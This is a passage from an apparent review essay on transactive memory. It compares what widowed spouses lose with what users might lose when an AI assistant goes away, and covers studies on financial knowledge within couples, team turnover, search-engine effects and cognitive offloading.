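Other findings also suggest that company helps. *Associations between widowhood status/duration, depression, and cognitive function among community-dwelling Indians* found that recent widowhood was associated with worse cognition, and that the link was weaker in households with several generations. The researchers questioned people only once, so they could not tell whether these households protected the survivor or whether healthier people were more likely to live in them. Li and colleagues found that rural Chinese widows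 recalled about 0.4 of a word more if their community had sports or recreation facilities, such as a dance space or a card room, which is roughly the average loss from widowhood. However, the result was significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard for a study that tested several kinds of facility in several groups.

### What a word list can't measure

All these studies used material that the dead spouse had never been responsible for. When an interviewer reads out ten words for a woman to remember, her husband has no part in the task even when he is alive. If she recalls as many words after his death as before, she can still learn a list as well as she used to, but she may not know things he kept track of for her, such as when the electricity bill is due.

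Tests of general knowledge can also miss what a widowed person loses. Barnier and colleagues visited 39 long-married couples, who named far more mutual friends together than their separate lists contained. If one of the husbands died, his wife could lose the names that came to mind only when they talked, but her score for naming animals alone in a minute might not change.

The question about the date may be a partial exception. In the study by Li and colleagues, scores for knowing the date fell more than scores on any other test. People often keep track of the date with help. If a husband mentions at breakfast that it is Thursday, his wife will probably know the day when an interviewer calls that afternoon. After he dies, she may get it wrong even though her memory is as good as ever. This explanation is only a guess, since grief or an emptier week could have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues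 also found no extra decline among widowed people on a measure that combined questions about the date with mental arithmetic.

The closest thing to evidence about the loss of a partner's help comes from medical records. *Partner Bereavement and Detection of Dementia* (Forbes, Wong and colleagues, 2019) compared 123,793 bereaved people in the UK with the same number of people of the same age and sex who still had a partner. In the first three months after the death, 367 of the bereaved were diagnosed with dementia, against 254 of the others. After adjustment for other differences, the bereaved had a 43% higher risk of a diagnosis. Dementia develops over many years, so bereavement could hardly have caused it so quickly. Forbes and colleagues think that many of these people already had dementia and that their partners had been making up for it. A husband might have been reminding his wife to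 take her tablets and finishing her sentences, so that nobody else noticed how much she was forgetting.

The extra diagnoses may have other explanations. Bereaved people saw doctors more often in those first months, at a rate of 16 visits a year against 12 for the others, and relatives who gather after a death may notice problems. The increase was much smaller when the researchers counted only people with two separate diagnoses. It was also about the same whether or not survivors lived alone, although one might expect someone else in the house to take over some of the partner's help.

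Over the whole follow-up, the bereaved were 6% less likely than the others to be diagnosed with dementia. Forbes and colleagues suspect that doctors were missing cases. Doctors need evidence that someone has been getting worse to diagnose dementia, and that evidence often comes from a husband or wife. A widow who lives alone may have nobody who remembers how she used to be.

### A direct test

To measure what a survivor loses, researchers would have to start while both partners were alive. They could ask each partner separately about their life together, including which tablets each of them takes, when the insurance is due, and who came to their daughter's wedding. They would then ask the couple the same questions together, and also test each partner on an ordinary word list. After one of them died, the survivor would repeat all the tests alone. People whose partners were still alive would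 do the same after a similar interval, to show how much anyone forgets in that time.

Suppose a couple can answer 80 out of 100 questions together and the wife can answer 55 alone. If she still answers 55 after her husband's death, her own memory has not declined, but she has lost access to 25 answers. If she now answers 45, she has lost another ten. The married comparison group would show how many of those ten losses were due to ordinary forgetting. If she has lost more than that and her score on the word list has also fallen, her memory has probably got worse in general. If her word list score has not fallen, she may be forgetting these particular things because nobody mentions them any more. The researchers could then offer the kind of hint her husband used to give, such as who sat next to her aunt at the wedding. Any answers she then remembered would be memories she still had but could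 no longer reach by herself.

Researchers could estimate the 25 lost answers from the first round of tests alone, without waiting for anyone to die. They need the second round only to find out whether the survivor's own memory changes too, and that would be slow. In Tromsø, only about one married person in sixteen lost a spouse in seven or eight years, so a study of a few dozen couples would be far too small. Recruiting couples in which one partner is terminally ill would be quicker, but the strain of caring would again be a factor. A partner's long trip or hospital stay might serve as a rough substitute for a death, although the couple could usually still talk by phone.

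The questions would also need to distinguish facts, such as when a bill is due, from skills, such as running the household's finances. Separate studies have examined what widows know about money.

### From a spouse to an AI assistant

Very little of the research on widowhood can predict what happens to people who lose an AI assistant, because most of the likely causes of decline have no counterpart. Widowed people may have nursed their spouse through a final illness and shared the same diet and smoking habits for decades. Losing an assistant involves neither, and it does not usually halve a household's income or leave someone alone in the house. Some people do grieve for a discontinued AI, but that doesn't make losing a tool for drafting letters comparable to losing a husband. The 0.19 standard deviation figure from rural and urban China, for example, is not a forecast of how losing an assistant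 would affect someone's memory.

A widow loses conversations that kept her mind busy, but losing an assistant might increase a person's daily mental activity, because they have to plan, write and remember things without its help. That work may be unwelcome, but it is at least practice. An assistant is also easier to replace than a spouse, although the new one starts without the information the old one had stored about the user.

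The division between the two kinds of loss still applies to assistants. A former user may remember a word list as well as ever but be unable to find what the assistant had stored. Prior differences are also still a problem. People who rely heavily on an assistant may have had worse memories or busier jobs before they started using it, so comparing them with people who never used one would repeat the mistake of comparing widows with married women.

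If Forbes and colleagues are right about the UK dementia records, a partner's help can hide a decline that the partner did not cause. An assistant that reminds an elderly man of his appointments and tidies up his emails could do the same. His family might first notice his failing memory the week the assistant stopped working, and they might well blame the assistant for it.

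## What happens to a skill once a partner takes it over?

A widow whose husband handled the money for thirty years may recall a word list as well as ever but not know how to compare two savings accounts. Researchers can test what each partner knows about money, which makes it a convenient example of a skill that one partner leaves to the other. The two main studies seem to disagree. In one, the partner who leaves the money to the other falls further behind in financial knowledge the longer the couple has been together. In the other, older wives narrow the gap with their husbands as widowhood approaches.

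### Who takes on the money

In *On a Need-to-Know Basis*, Ward and Lynch (2019) wanted to explain why so many adults know little about money and why teaching them rarely works. They argued that people learn about money when they think they need to, and that someone whose partner handles it may never feel the need.

When Ward and Lynch surveyed new couples, they found that the job of managing money tended to go to whoever was doing less of the other shared work, such as the laundry. Knowing more about money did not decide who took it on. In *Is Your Partner Wrecking Your Financial Literacy?*, an account of the research by the McCombs School of Business, Ward adds that the job went to the one "who hated it the least".

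The partners did differ in other ways. Derek Tharp, a finance professor who reviewed the study for a financial planning website, notes that people who took on the finances were more likely to want the job and to feel able to find financial information. Some of the differences seen decades later may therefore have existed from the start.

Ward and Lynch also ran an experiment in which they gave people in new couples false feedback about how much their partner knew about health and money. Those led to believe their partner understood health but not money were much more likely to learn and remember new financial facts, even if they felt unsure about the subject. Because the researchers invented the feedback, the partner's real knowledge can't explain the result. People's beliefs about their partner, which form part of their directory, changed what they bothered to learn. This is the paper's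 best evidence that relying on someone causes a person to learn less, although it covers only a single occasion.

### Years of leaving it to someone else

To see what happens over a longer time, Ward and Lynch compared people who had been with their partners for between a month and 49 years. They asked how much responsibility each person had for money, and tested their financial knowledge with 13 questions. CU Boulder's *Romantic partners lose financial literacy over time; here's how to stop it* (2019) gives some questions that Lynch recommends to couples. One is how long it would take to pay off a $3,000 credit card debt at 1% interest a month by paying $30 a month. The debt would never be paid off, because the interest is also $30 a month.

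Partners in new couples had similar financial knowledge. Among people who had been together longer, those in charge of the money knew more than people in new couples, while those who left it to their partner did not. The gap between partners was not statistically significant within the first five years, according to *Will your clients be remembered with fondness or anger*, a Financial Advisor report of a talk by Lynch. Couples who split the job equally seemed to gain only a little knowledge.

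It is less clear whether the partner who delegates gets worse. Ward and Lynch say in their abstract only that low responsibility was not associated with increases in knowledge. The university's announcement, *Gap in Financial Literacy Widens for Couples the Longer the Relationship Lasts*, goes further and reports a decline in knowledge.

In the final study, the researchers asked each partner to make financial decisions alone, such as choosing a car loan or an investment fund. Partners with more responsibility for money chose better. Participants could also read expert information before deciding, which should have helped those who knew least, but those who had handed over the most responsibility for the longest were the least likely to read it.

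This is the most worrying result in the paper, because a person who lacks knowledge can look things up or ask an adviser, but someone who avoids the subject will do neither. Ward and Lynch call the combination of ignorance and avoidance "double trouble", according to Eisenberg in *Dangers Spouses Face When They're Left Out of Money Decisions*. However, the participants had not lost their partners. Someone who skips the reading in a study might read it carefully when the pension is real and nobody else will deal with it.

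Tharp points out a more basic weakness, which is that Ward and Lynch did not follow the same couples over the years, so their comparison of short and long relationships shows only a correlation. People who hand over all the finances may already differ from people who keep half of them. Ward and Lynch concluded that neither partners switching roles nor changes in who was still in the sample could explain the widening gap. But if people who dislike looking up financial information are the ones who delegate, they would read less in the final study whether or not delegating had changed them.

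### Wives who catch up

Hsu (2011), in *Aging and Strategic Learning*, studied 233 older couples from a national US survey of people aged 51 and over and their spouses. Husbands and wives each judged 24 statements about money true or false and said how sure they were. On average, wives scored 0.37 standard deviations lower than their husbands, and only 16% of wives said they knew the most about the family's finances.

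Hsu then used official life tables to estimate how long each wife had before she could expect to be widowed, which averaged about 14 years. For each year closer to expected widowhood, a wife's score was about 0.04 standard deviations higher relative to her husband's. If all the wives learned at this rate, the average gap would close in a little over nine years, and about 80% of wives would catch up with their husbands before they could expect to be widowed.

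The 80% is a projection from comparing different couples, not an observation of wives catching up, because Hsu's data are cross-sectional, with one test score per person from 2008. The life tables go largely by age, so a wife who is "closer to widowhood" is usually just a wife with an older husband. The estimate of 0.04 is also statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

The gap between spouses would also narrow if older husbands were forgetting what they used to know. Hsu tried to rule this out by adjusting for both spouses' memory, reasoning and mental speed. On most of the other mental tests, wives did not gain on their husbands in the same way. But Best and Mooney (2025), in *Age Related Change in Financial Literacy*, cite studies that followed people over several years and found moderate declines in financial literacy after 60. Forgetting could therefore still explain part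 of the result.

A generational difference is a less likely explanation. Younger wives in the sample had generally married later and faced a higher risk of divorce, so they had more reason to learn about money early in life. That should have favored them over the older wives, but Hsu found the opposite.

In a later version of the paper, Hsu added data on the same married women from 2002 to 2010. As their expected widowhood drew nearer, they became more likely to follow the stock market, to answer a question about future share prices instead of saying they didn't know, and to be right about whether prices would rise. These measures are crude, and the last must depend a good deal on luck. But the changes were in the women themselves, so a husband's forgetting can't explain them. Hsu also found that the link between approaching widowhood and knowledge was stronger among wives who did not already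 manage the money, as we would expect if they were preparing to take over.

Both studies could be right. Ward and Lynch included couples who had recently got together, while Hsu's were mostly in late middle age or older. The gap may open over the first few decades and narrow when one partner can see that the arrangement will soon end. Ward told Mic, in *Why being good at money isn't always the best trait to seek*, that older adults who see the loss coming "do okay".

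Some couples change roles before either spouse dies. *Who Answers the Household Financial Questions* (Curl and Mudzonga, 2019) followed 6,755 older American households and found that in about 18% of them, a different spouse took over answering the survey's money questions at some point between 2006 and 2014. A change was more likely when the spouse who had been answering had lower cognitive ability. Hsu cites research in which healthy spouses often took over well after their partners had begun to have trouble with money. Even then, a wife who takes over may still be able to ask her husband where things are.

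### What a backup skill is worth

Hsu explains late learning with a simple economic model. Learning about money takes a wife time, and in the model she gains nothing from it while her husband manages their finances. She should therefore put it off, but learn before he dies, because a widow who knows nothing about money can't use her savings properly. Paying an adviser would not entirely solve the problem, since she has to know enough to choose an honest one.

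The value to her of learning a little more in year t, while her husband is alive, is

Pₜ = [β(1 − δ)]ᴰ⁻ᵗ × (1 + β + β² + … + βᵀ⁻ᴰ) × v′(Kₜ)

The variable t counts the years since the wedding. The husband dies in year D and the wife in year T. K is how much she already knows, and v′(K) is what a little more knowledge would be worth to her in each year that she uses it. The discount factor, β, reflects that people care less about benefits they must wait for. If β is 0.97, a benefit a year from now counts for 97% of the same benefit today. δ is the share of an unused skill that fades each year.

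The first part of the formula shrinks the value for every year she has to wait, both because the benefit is further off and because she will have forgotten some of what she learned. The sum in the middle adds up the years of widowhood in which she will use the skill. By then she is practising it, so Hsu assumes it no longer fades.

Suppose that understanding the pension would save a widow $100 in the year her husband dies and in each of the next 13 years. (The $100 is invented, but 13 years is about the average length of widowhood that Hsu expected for her sample.) With a yearly discount factor (β) of 0.97, these savings are worth $1,157 to her when he dies. Hsu sets the yearly rate of forgetting (δ) at 0.03, so each year between learning and his death multiplies the value by 0.97 twice, once for impatience and once for forgetting. Learning one year before he dies is worth $1,089 to her,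 and learning ten years before is worth $629. The value of learning rises by about 6% a year as his death approaches.

Some skills fade much faster, or go out of date when a bank redesigns its website. If she lost 30% of the skill each year, learning it one year ahead would still be worth $786, but learning it ten years ahead would be worth only $24. A wife who knew the date would be right to put off learning such a skill until almost the last moment.

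### A partner who may go without warning

It isn't always possible to estimate when a partner will leave. The user of an AI assistant, for example, has no life expectancy table to consult. The following adaptation of Hsu's formula is an illustration and does not come from the paper.

Suppose that every year there is the same 10% chance of losing the partner, and that the skill would be as useful afterwards as in the widow's case. There is a 10% chance that the person will need it after one year, when what they learn now would be worth $1,089. There is a 9% chance that they will need it after two years, when it would be worth $1,024, and so on. If h is the yearly chance of loss, adding up all the possibilities gives

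P = hβ(1 − δ) ÷ [1 − (1 − h)β(1 − δ)] × (value of the skill at the time of the loss)

| | Skill fades by 3% a year | Skill fades by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a known date, ten years away | $629 | $24 |
| Loss on a known date, one year away | $1,089 | $786 |
| 10% chance of loss every year | $711 | $202 |

Neither t nor D appears in the new formula. If the partner is still there next year, the person faces the same 10% chance, and learning the slow-fading skill is again worth $711. It is as though the loss were always about eight years away. The person's reason to prepare never rises, and it slowly falls if they are also getting older, because they have fewer years left to use the skill.

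This matters when learning takes a lot of time and effort, say $750 worth. A wife who knew when her husband would die would start learning the slow-fading skill seven years before, when its value first exceeded $750. Someone with a 10% chance of loss every year would never start. If the chance were 20%, the skill would be worth $881, and they should learn it immediately. If the chance stays the same every year, a person who has no good reason to learn on the first day won't have one later, unless something changes the odds, such as an announcement that the service is closing.

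Hsu notes that the model's predictions still hold if the wife doesn't know when her husband will die. An old man's chance of dying goes up every year, so his wife's reason to learn goes up too. The reason to learn stays flat in the illustration because the risk is the same every year, not merely because the timing is uncertain.

The illustration leaves out how long the skill takes to learn. Someone who can learn it in an afternoon loses little by waiting until the partner has gone, but someone who needs two years might do badly in the meantime. The illustration also assumes, as Hsu does, that a backup skill is useless until the partner has gone. But a wife who understands the pension can catch her husband's mistakes while he still manages it, and a person who can write a decent letter can tell when an assistant has written a bad one.

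Never learning the skill can also be a reasonable decision. Tharp observes that only about 3.8% of men aged 25 die before 50, and that a young couple can insure against much of the risk. The spouses who take full charge of the money are the ones who know most about it, so a couple who insist on sharing the job equally may make worse decisions for decades. Tharp thinks it may matter more that the other spouse knows where to get help. The final study by Ward and Lynch gives reason to doubt that this spouse would use that help.

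### When a team loses a member

*Exploring the benefits and boundaries of transactive memory systems* (2014) reports an experiment in which 78 teams of four each lost a member without warning during a simulated command-and-control task. Teams with a good system for sharing what they knew did better after the loss than teams with a poor one. This advantage shrank when the missing person had a critical role, because the others then found it harder to make a new plan.

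A replacement does not necessarily solve the problem. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which groups with one new member did worse than both unchanged groups and groups made up entirely of new people. The existing members tended to ignore what the newcomer could contribute and expected them to fill the role of the person who had left.

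In an experiment, Argote and colleagues gave 109 groups of four problems to solve together. In some groups everyone could talk to everyone else, and in others all messages had to go through one person. Groups that could talk freely did better if their membership stayed the same, while groups that relied on one person did better if a member was replaced. The researchers argue that people who talk freely adapt their way of working to one another, which a newcomer can't easily see or fit into. When messages go through one person, a newcomer can tell at once whom to report to. A long-married couple is an extreme case of a group that talks freely, since they have had decades to adapt to each other and may never have explained their arrangements to anyone.

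Research on teams applies only partly to couples. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, notes that researchers have mostly studied teams that newcomers join, and know little about teams that lose someone and don't replace them. A team of four that loses a member still has three people who can work out together what that person used to do, while a widow has to work it out alone.

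## In what sense is an AI assistant a memory partner?

Wegner and his colleagues devised the theory of transactive memory to explain how couples remember things together, but psychologists were applying it to machines, starting with search engines, well before AI assistants existed. People use search engines, as they use notebooks, to avoid having to remember things. To be a memory partner in Wegner's sense, a machine would also have to share the work of taking in, keeping and finding information, and each side would need some record of what the other holds. Assistants come closer to this than search engines did, mainly because many of them now keep information about their users.

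### Remembering where to look

Wegner helped run the best-known study of search engines and memory. *Google effects on memory* (2011), which he wrote with Betsy Sparrow and Jenny Liu, reported that people remembered less of something when they expected to be able to look it up later, but were better at remembering where to find it. In one of the four experiments, people typed trivia statements that a computer saved in named folders, and they remembered the folders better than the statements. They had kept a directory entry and left the contents to the computer, much as the wife in the earlier example knows only that her husband has the electricity bill.

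Another of the experiments tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Participants answered easy or difficult trivia questions, then named the colour of words on a screen as fast as they could. After difficult questions, they were slower to name the colour of words like "Google", as if the meaning had distracted them.

Other researchers have failed to reproduce this result. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues reported repeating the experiment with 104 people, then adding more to reach 234. They found no significant effect at either stage, with p-values of 0.26 and 0.45 according to *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word several times, used computer words chosen in 2006, and given people a new six-digit number to memorise only for each block of words, whereas the original study gave a new one for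 every word. Researchers in Berlin changed all three things in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* and still did not find the effect. After hard questions, their participants responded to internet words in 821 milliseconds and to other words in 825.

The Berlin researchers also asked people what they normally did when faced with a hard question, and 57 of the 78 who answered said they looked it up online. So most of them treat the internet as a source, whether or not the word "Google" slows them down.

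The finding that people remember less of what they expect to look up has held up better. Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information, provided they believed the saving was reliable. A user who doubts that an assistant has saved something would therefore have a reason to remember it.

### How an assistant stores facts about its user

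Conversations do not normally change the language model inside an assistant. The model produces each reply from the text it receives, so it can use information about a particular person only if that text includes it. A memory feature adds this information to the text.

Suppose a user pastes in an electricity bill and asks about the standing charge. The assistant's software, often using the model itself, picks out something that may matter later and writes a short note, such as "electricity bill due on the 14th". It saves the note outside the model, usually on the company's servers. When the user starts a new conversation a week later, the software may add all its notes to the beginning of the text the model receives, or search the notes and old conversations for passages that seem relevant. The model then receives the note with the user's question and can reply that the bill is due on Thursday.

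This is like a medical practice where a different doctor sees the patient each time but reads the file first. Errors can occur at any stage. The software may never write the note, may write it wrongly, or may fail to find it because the user's question uses a different word, such as "utilities". It may also find a note that was true in March but is now out of date. The user sees only a wrong or unhelpful answer and can't easily tell which failure caused it.

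OpenAI let ChatGPT save facts in 2024 and draw on users' past conversations in 2025. OpenAI's main competitors have introduced similar features. As of late 2026, some systems save information without being asked. *Hivemind* (2026) describes workplace assistants that record decisions, the reasons behind them and the lessons of past failures while people work, and proposes a way to share these records across an organisation. Such systems capture only the part of people's knowledge that comes up while they are using the assistant.

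Stored notes are not always enough to keep track of a long project. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a study of scholarly work with AI, describes a memory document for settled content and an instruction file for how the work should proceed. Even with both files, the human participant had to keep track of where the project stood, while the system restated what it received. The study concludes that the conditions for a transactive memory system did not arise, because such a system needs a partner that retains its share of the knowledge over time.

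### Who knows what about whom

A person and an assistant can divide encoding, storage and retrieval between them. For example, the user can paste in a bill without reading it, and the assistant can supply the due date later. But the assistant takes in only what reaches it through conversation or through an email account or calendar the user has connected. A spouse also notices things at home without being told.

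Users have a directory too. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI for knowledge work and found that they had formed a good idea of what it could do. Automatic saving may make it harder for users to keep track of what the assistant has stored. A wife who leaves the bill on her husband's desk knows that he has it, but a user whose assistant has saved a due date unprompted may not realise that the assistant has it.

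The interviews are most dated in what they say about the assistant's side of the directory. Participants said that an assistant could pick up what they knew during one conversation but lost it in the next. "So it's always like a restart," one of them said. Meske and colleagues concluded that generative AI has no lasting record of who knows what. Although the paper appeared in October 2026, that conclusion describes an assistant with no memory between conversations. An assistant with persistent memory can store a note that its user is a psychologist and leave out the basics next time.

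However, an assistant makes less use of that record than a colleague would. A colleague who knows that you are a psychologist may ask you a question about psychology. An assistant with the same information will usually just adjust its answers to suit you, which is useful but doesn't draw on what you know.

The interviewees also decided what they would do and what the assistant would do. They compared it to an employee or a service provider, and one complained that it "only ever reacts to what I give it". Reminders and agents that work through long tasks have made this less true. In *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?*, Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026) expect such features to bring assistants closer to being real memory partners. But the user still normally sets the goal. Couples, by contrast, can drift into a division of labour that neither partner chose, and either partner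 can object to it.

When a couple's shared memory system works well, the wife trusts the due date her husband gives her without checking it. The interviewees checked the AI's answers even though they thought it knew a great deal. Meske and colleagues had expected from the theory that people would drop an unreliable partner. They suggest instead that a person's directory can mark a source as one to consult and then verify.

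### Questionnaires and a classroom experiment

In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) surveyed 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, about their work with generative AI. Their questionnaire, which they introduced in *Cultural Variations in Human-AI Partnership*, covers people's confidence in their ability to think and remember, and adapts the three signs of a transactive memory system to AI.

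Students who were more familiar with AI tended to report a clearer division of labour with it, and those who reported a clearer division were more likely to say that they had thought critically about its output. Once the researchers accounted for the division of labour, familiarity made no difference to reported critical thinking, so they argue that how students organise the work matters more than how well they know the tool. The link between familiarity and the division of labour was stronger in the United States (an estimate of 0.68) than in Türkiye (0.42).

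These findings come from one survey at one point in time, so the order of events is an assumption. Students who already think critically may divide the work more carefully. The survey measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question that students answered about themselves, and the factor most closely related to it had a correlation of only 0.17.

The survey gives little reason to conclude that the students and the AI formed a transactive memory system. Researchers look for specialization, credibility and coordination appearing together. Only the students filled in the questionnaire, and their answers about specialization and coordination merged into one factor, while credibility was almost unrelated to critical thinking (a correlation of 0.03). In the earlier study, the teamwork questions grouped differently among the 437 people in Türkiye than among the 476 in the United States.

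In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) tried to change one of the signs. They gave students on a visual analytics course a small language model that runs on a laptop and makes frequent mistakes. They randomly assigned the students to think through each task before consulting the model, to consult it and then check its output against the course materials, or to use it however they liked. Forty-two students completed surveys before, during and after the course.

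By the end, students who had to think first gave the model the lowest credibility scores, averaging 5.65 after adjusting for their starting scores. Those who had to check its output averaged 6.22, and those with no restrictions averaged 6.60. Only the difference between the think-first and unrestricted groups was statistically significant. The groups did not differ in how they said they divided the work.

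Islam and colleagues suggest that the weak model helped because its errors were easy to notice. Their experiment can't show this, because every student used the same weak model. The students who used it freely had come to trust it more by the middle of the course, so its mistakes alone did not make them sceptical on average. The instruction to think first seems to have done more to make students sceptical. The researchers measured only what students said about the model, so it is unknown whether the group given that instruction actually checked more or learned more.

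Some students thought of the AI as a subordinate, and one called it "a very efficient but sometimes incorrect employee of mine". Another felt they were working with a partner wiser than themselves. *Shifting Roles, Evolving Relations* found the same split between users who see generative AI as a tool and those who see it as a partner. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, did not think it evident that teams of people and AI could develop transactive memory at all, and these studies have not settled the matter.

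### Mistaking the assistant's knowledge for one's own

To use a directory well, people also need to know what they know themselves. A man who wrongly thinks he could work out his own tax won't see any need to learn before he loses his accountant. Using search engines seems to make people overestimate their own knowledge. Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported in 2015 that people who had looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, afterwards felt better able to explain unrelated things. In 2021 Adrian Ward reported that people who answered general-knowledge questions with Google became more confident in their own memory and expected to do better on a later quiz without the internet.

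The best-known evidence on generative AI comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each.

| | Average out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Score of 3,543 people without AI, from an earlier study | 9.45 |
| Participants' score with AI | 12.98 |
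| Score of the AI alone | 13.65 |
| Participants' estimate of their score with AI | 16.50 |
| Participants' estimate of the AI's score alone | 17.74 |
| Participants' estimate of their score without AI | 11.61 |

Participants did better than people without AI but overestimated their scores by about three and a half points. They were also bad at telling which of their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. People who knew more about the technology overestimated themselves slightly more. Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, whom they paid to estimate accurately.

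Participants thought the AI alone would get nearly 18 problems right, four more than it did. They may have overestimated their own scores mainly because they overestimated the AI, rather than because they took credit for its ability. If so, the error should shrink as models improve, since an estimate of 16 or 17 would be too low for someone using a model that solves nearly every problem.

The last row of the table matters most for someone who might lose an assistant. Participants thought they would have solved 11.61 problems alone, about two more than a different group solved in the earlier study, though the two groups may not have been equally able. But participants had given almost the same estimate before they started (11.64), so working through the problems with ChatGPT did not raise their opinion of their own reasoning. Ward's participants, by contrast, became more confident in themselves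 after using Google.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found no sign that AI inflates people's expectations. On average, its 704 participants underestimated their scores on a six-question final test. People who had worked without AI underestimated by 0.93 questions and people who had used AI alone by 0.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) is more pessimistic. It concludes that heavy or unreflective use of AI erodes people's ability to monitor their own thinking, because quick, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally makes them stop and check. This is plausible, but the two experiments with predictions and estimates can't show whether years of heavy use have effects that a single session doesn't.

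### Part of the mind, a partner or a support?

Philosophers disagree about how to classify a tool like an AI assistant, and the answer affects what a person loses when it goes. Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his memory, partly because he trusts it automatically and because he consciously accepted its contents earlier.

If Otto kept his addresses and appointments in an assistant instead, and told it what to save, he could meet all four of their conditions. Wilson and colleagues think that more and more people will. But the interviewees who checked every answer did not trust the AI automatically, and a user does not consciously accept a note that the software wrote unprompted. The assistant's general ability fits the conditions even less well, because a tenant who asks it to explain a clause has never known or accepted the answer before. So at most part of the personal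 store belongs to the user's mind.

Clark returned to the subject in a 2025 essay on generative AI, arguing that it is human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that people should learn to judge when to trust what AI produces. That advice fits a little awkwardly with the notebook example, since Otto trusts his notebook without thinking. Clark could reply that people also question their own memories when something seems wrong.

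If the assistant is part of the person's mind, deleting what it has stored is closer to damaging their memory than to taking their property. Clark and Chalmers accepted this kind of consequence, writing that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person.

Heersmink and Sutton rejected the idea that the web is a partner, because information flows mostly from the web to the user. They asked instead how deeply a tool is integrated into someone's thinking, which depends on factors such as how reliably the person can reach it, how much they trust it and how closely it fits their needs. Wilson and colleagues summarise Heersmink and Sutton's ratings as low to medium for Wikipedia and medium to high for Google search. Heersmink and Sutton concluded that the web is better seen as scaffolding for memory. Wilson and colleagues reply that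 an assistant would rate higher, since users can tell it what to remember and it can adapt to them.

Scaffolding, in the strict sense, is temporary. A builder takes it down when the wall can stand, and a learner who has used an assistant to memorise Spanish verbs should be able to manage without it. Losing the assistant early would interrupt the learning, but losing it late should do very little harm. An assistant that tells someone every morning where they left their keys is not scaffolding in this sense, because it does not teach them to find the keys themselves. Wilson and colleagues warn that people can use the word to make permanent reliance sound educational.

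If the assistant is a memory partner, then when it goes, its user should lose what Wegner and his colleagues expected a surviving spouse to lose, including the cues that used to bring back the user's own memories.

The partner and scaffolding views are more useful for predicting what happens after a person loses the assistant, because researchers can test what the person can still do. The extended-mind view is mainly useful for judging how serious it is to take someone's assistant away. One person may also use the same assistant in all these ways, keeping a list of medicines in it, talking over old holidays with it and learning Spanish from it.

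### What a spouse does differently

An assistant covers far more subjects than any spouse. In 2013, Ward called the internet a "supernormal stimulus", meaning an exaggerated version of what people look for in a memory partner. They want someone knowledgeable and easy to reach, and the internet is always available and seems to know everything. A husband who is bad at remembering birthdays leaves that job to his wife, but an assistant that is fairly good at everything doesn't limit what its user hands over in this way.

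A company also controls the assistant. It decides which model reads the notes, how long to keep them and what the service costs, even if users can view, delete or export the notes. A husband may forget details of his wedding or refuse to talk about them, but no third party has this kind of control over his memory.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that the assistant does not rely on the user in return. AI companies may use conversations to improve their models, but no assistant depends on one particular person to remember the dentist's appointment. In a marriage, each partner has to keep remembering their share because the other needs it, and each has some chance of noticing when the other starts to forget. If a wife who has always remembered the birthdays forgets her sister-in-law's, her husband will probably hear about it. But if an assistant also keeps track of the birthdays, it will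 remind her in time, and neither of them will find out that she had forgotten.

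## How do people perform when the assistant is taken away?

Researchers can take the assistant away and measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without a partner or assistant. Most people do worse at first, just as an accountant adds more slowly without a calculator. To learn whether the help has changed people's own abilities, researchers compare them with similar people who never had an assistant.

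People who have had help could do worse than that comparison group for several reasons. They may never have stored some information because they expected to look it up. They may have missed the practice that would have taught them a skill, or let a skill fade by not using it. They may also be able to do the task but unwilling to try. There is some evidence for each of these, but very little on fading skills, because most of the experiments last less than an hour.

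### Losing a saved list

In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025) had 40 students type words into a document as they appeared on screen. When tested on the first two lists, of 20 words each, students could see what they had typed, so they scored almost perfectly and had good reason to trust the document. The third list had 48 words from eight categories, in random order. Before it began, the researchers told half the students that they would not get their typed list back this time. The other half found out only at the test.

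Everyone had typed the same words at the same speed, so the two groups differed only in what they expected. Those who had expected to have the list recalled far fewer words. The students then saw the 48 words mixed with 48 new ones and said which had been on the list. Those who had expected to have it recognised 68% of the old words, against 85% for those who knew they would lose it. They also wrongly identified more of the new words as old, 20% against 11%. The results were almost the same when 40 more students did the experiment in a laboratory.

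The students who had trusted the list also remembered fewer of the eight categories, and fewer words from each category they did remember. Someone who loses a shopping list might therefore forget the yoghurt and also that they needed anything from the dairy aisle. Earlier experiments by Lu and colleagues had found that people remembered the gist of what they saved, but those lists had only 10 to 15 words on a single, obvious theme.

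Most of this forgetting probably happens because people never learn the words properly. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* cites a finding by Kelly and Risko that people spend less time studying a word list if they expect to have it at the test. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) found that relying on an external store harmed memory less when people knew that a memory test was coming. Even people who had to rely on the store as much as possible remembered much more if they were warned about the test. So people can use a store and still learn what is in it, but they usually don't try to.

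People also make less effort to keep a plan in mind when they expect a reminder. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) asked 320 students to judge whether strings of letters were real words. If a particular word came up, such as "dune", they also had to press the space bar and type its partner, "manor". In the first session, some students had reminders on the screen and others did not. Before the second session, the researchers promised reminders to some of those who had already had them and told the rest that they had a 50% chance of getting them. They then withheld the reminders from about half of each group.

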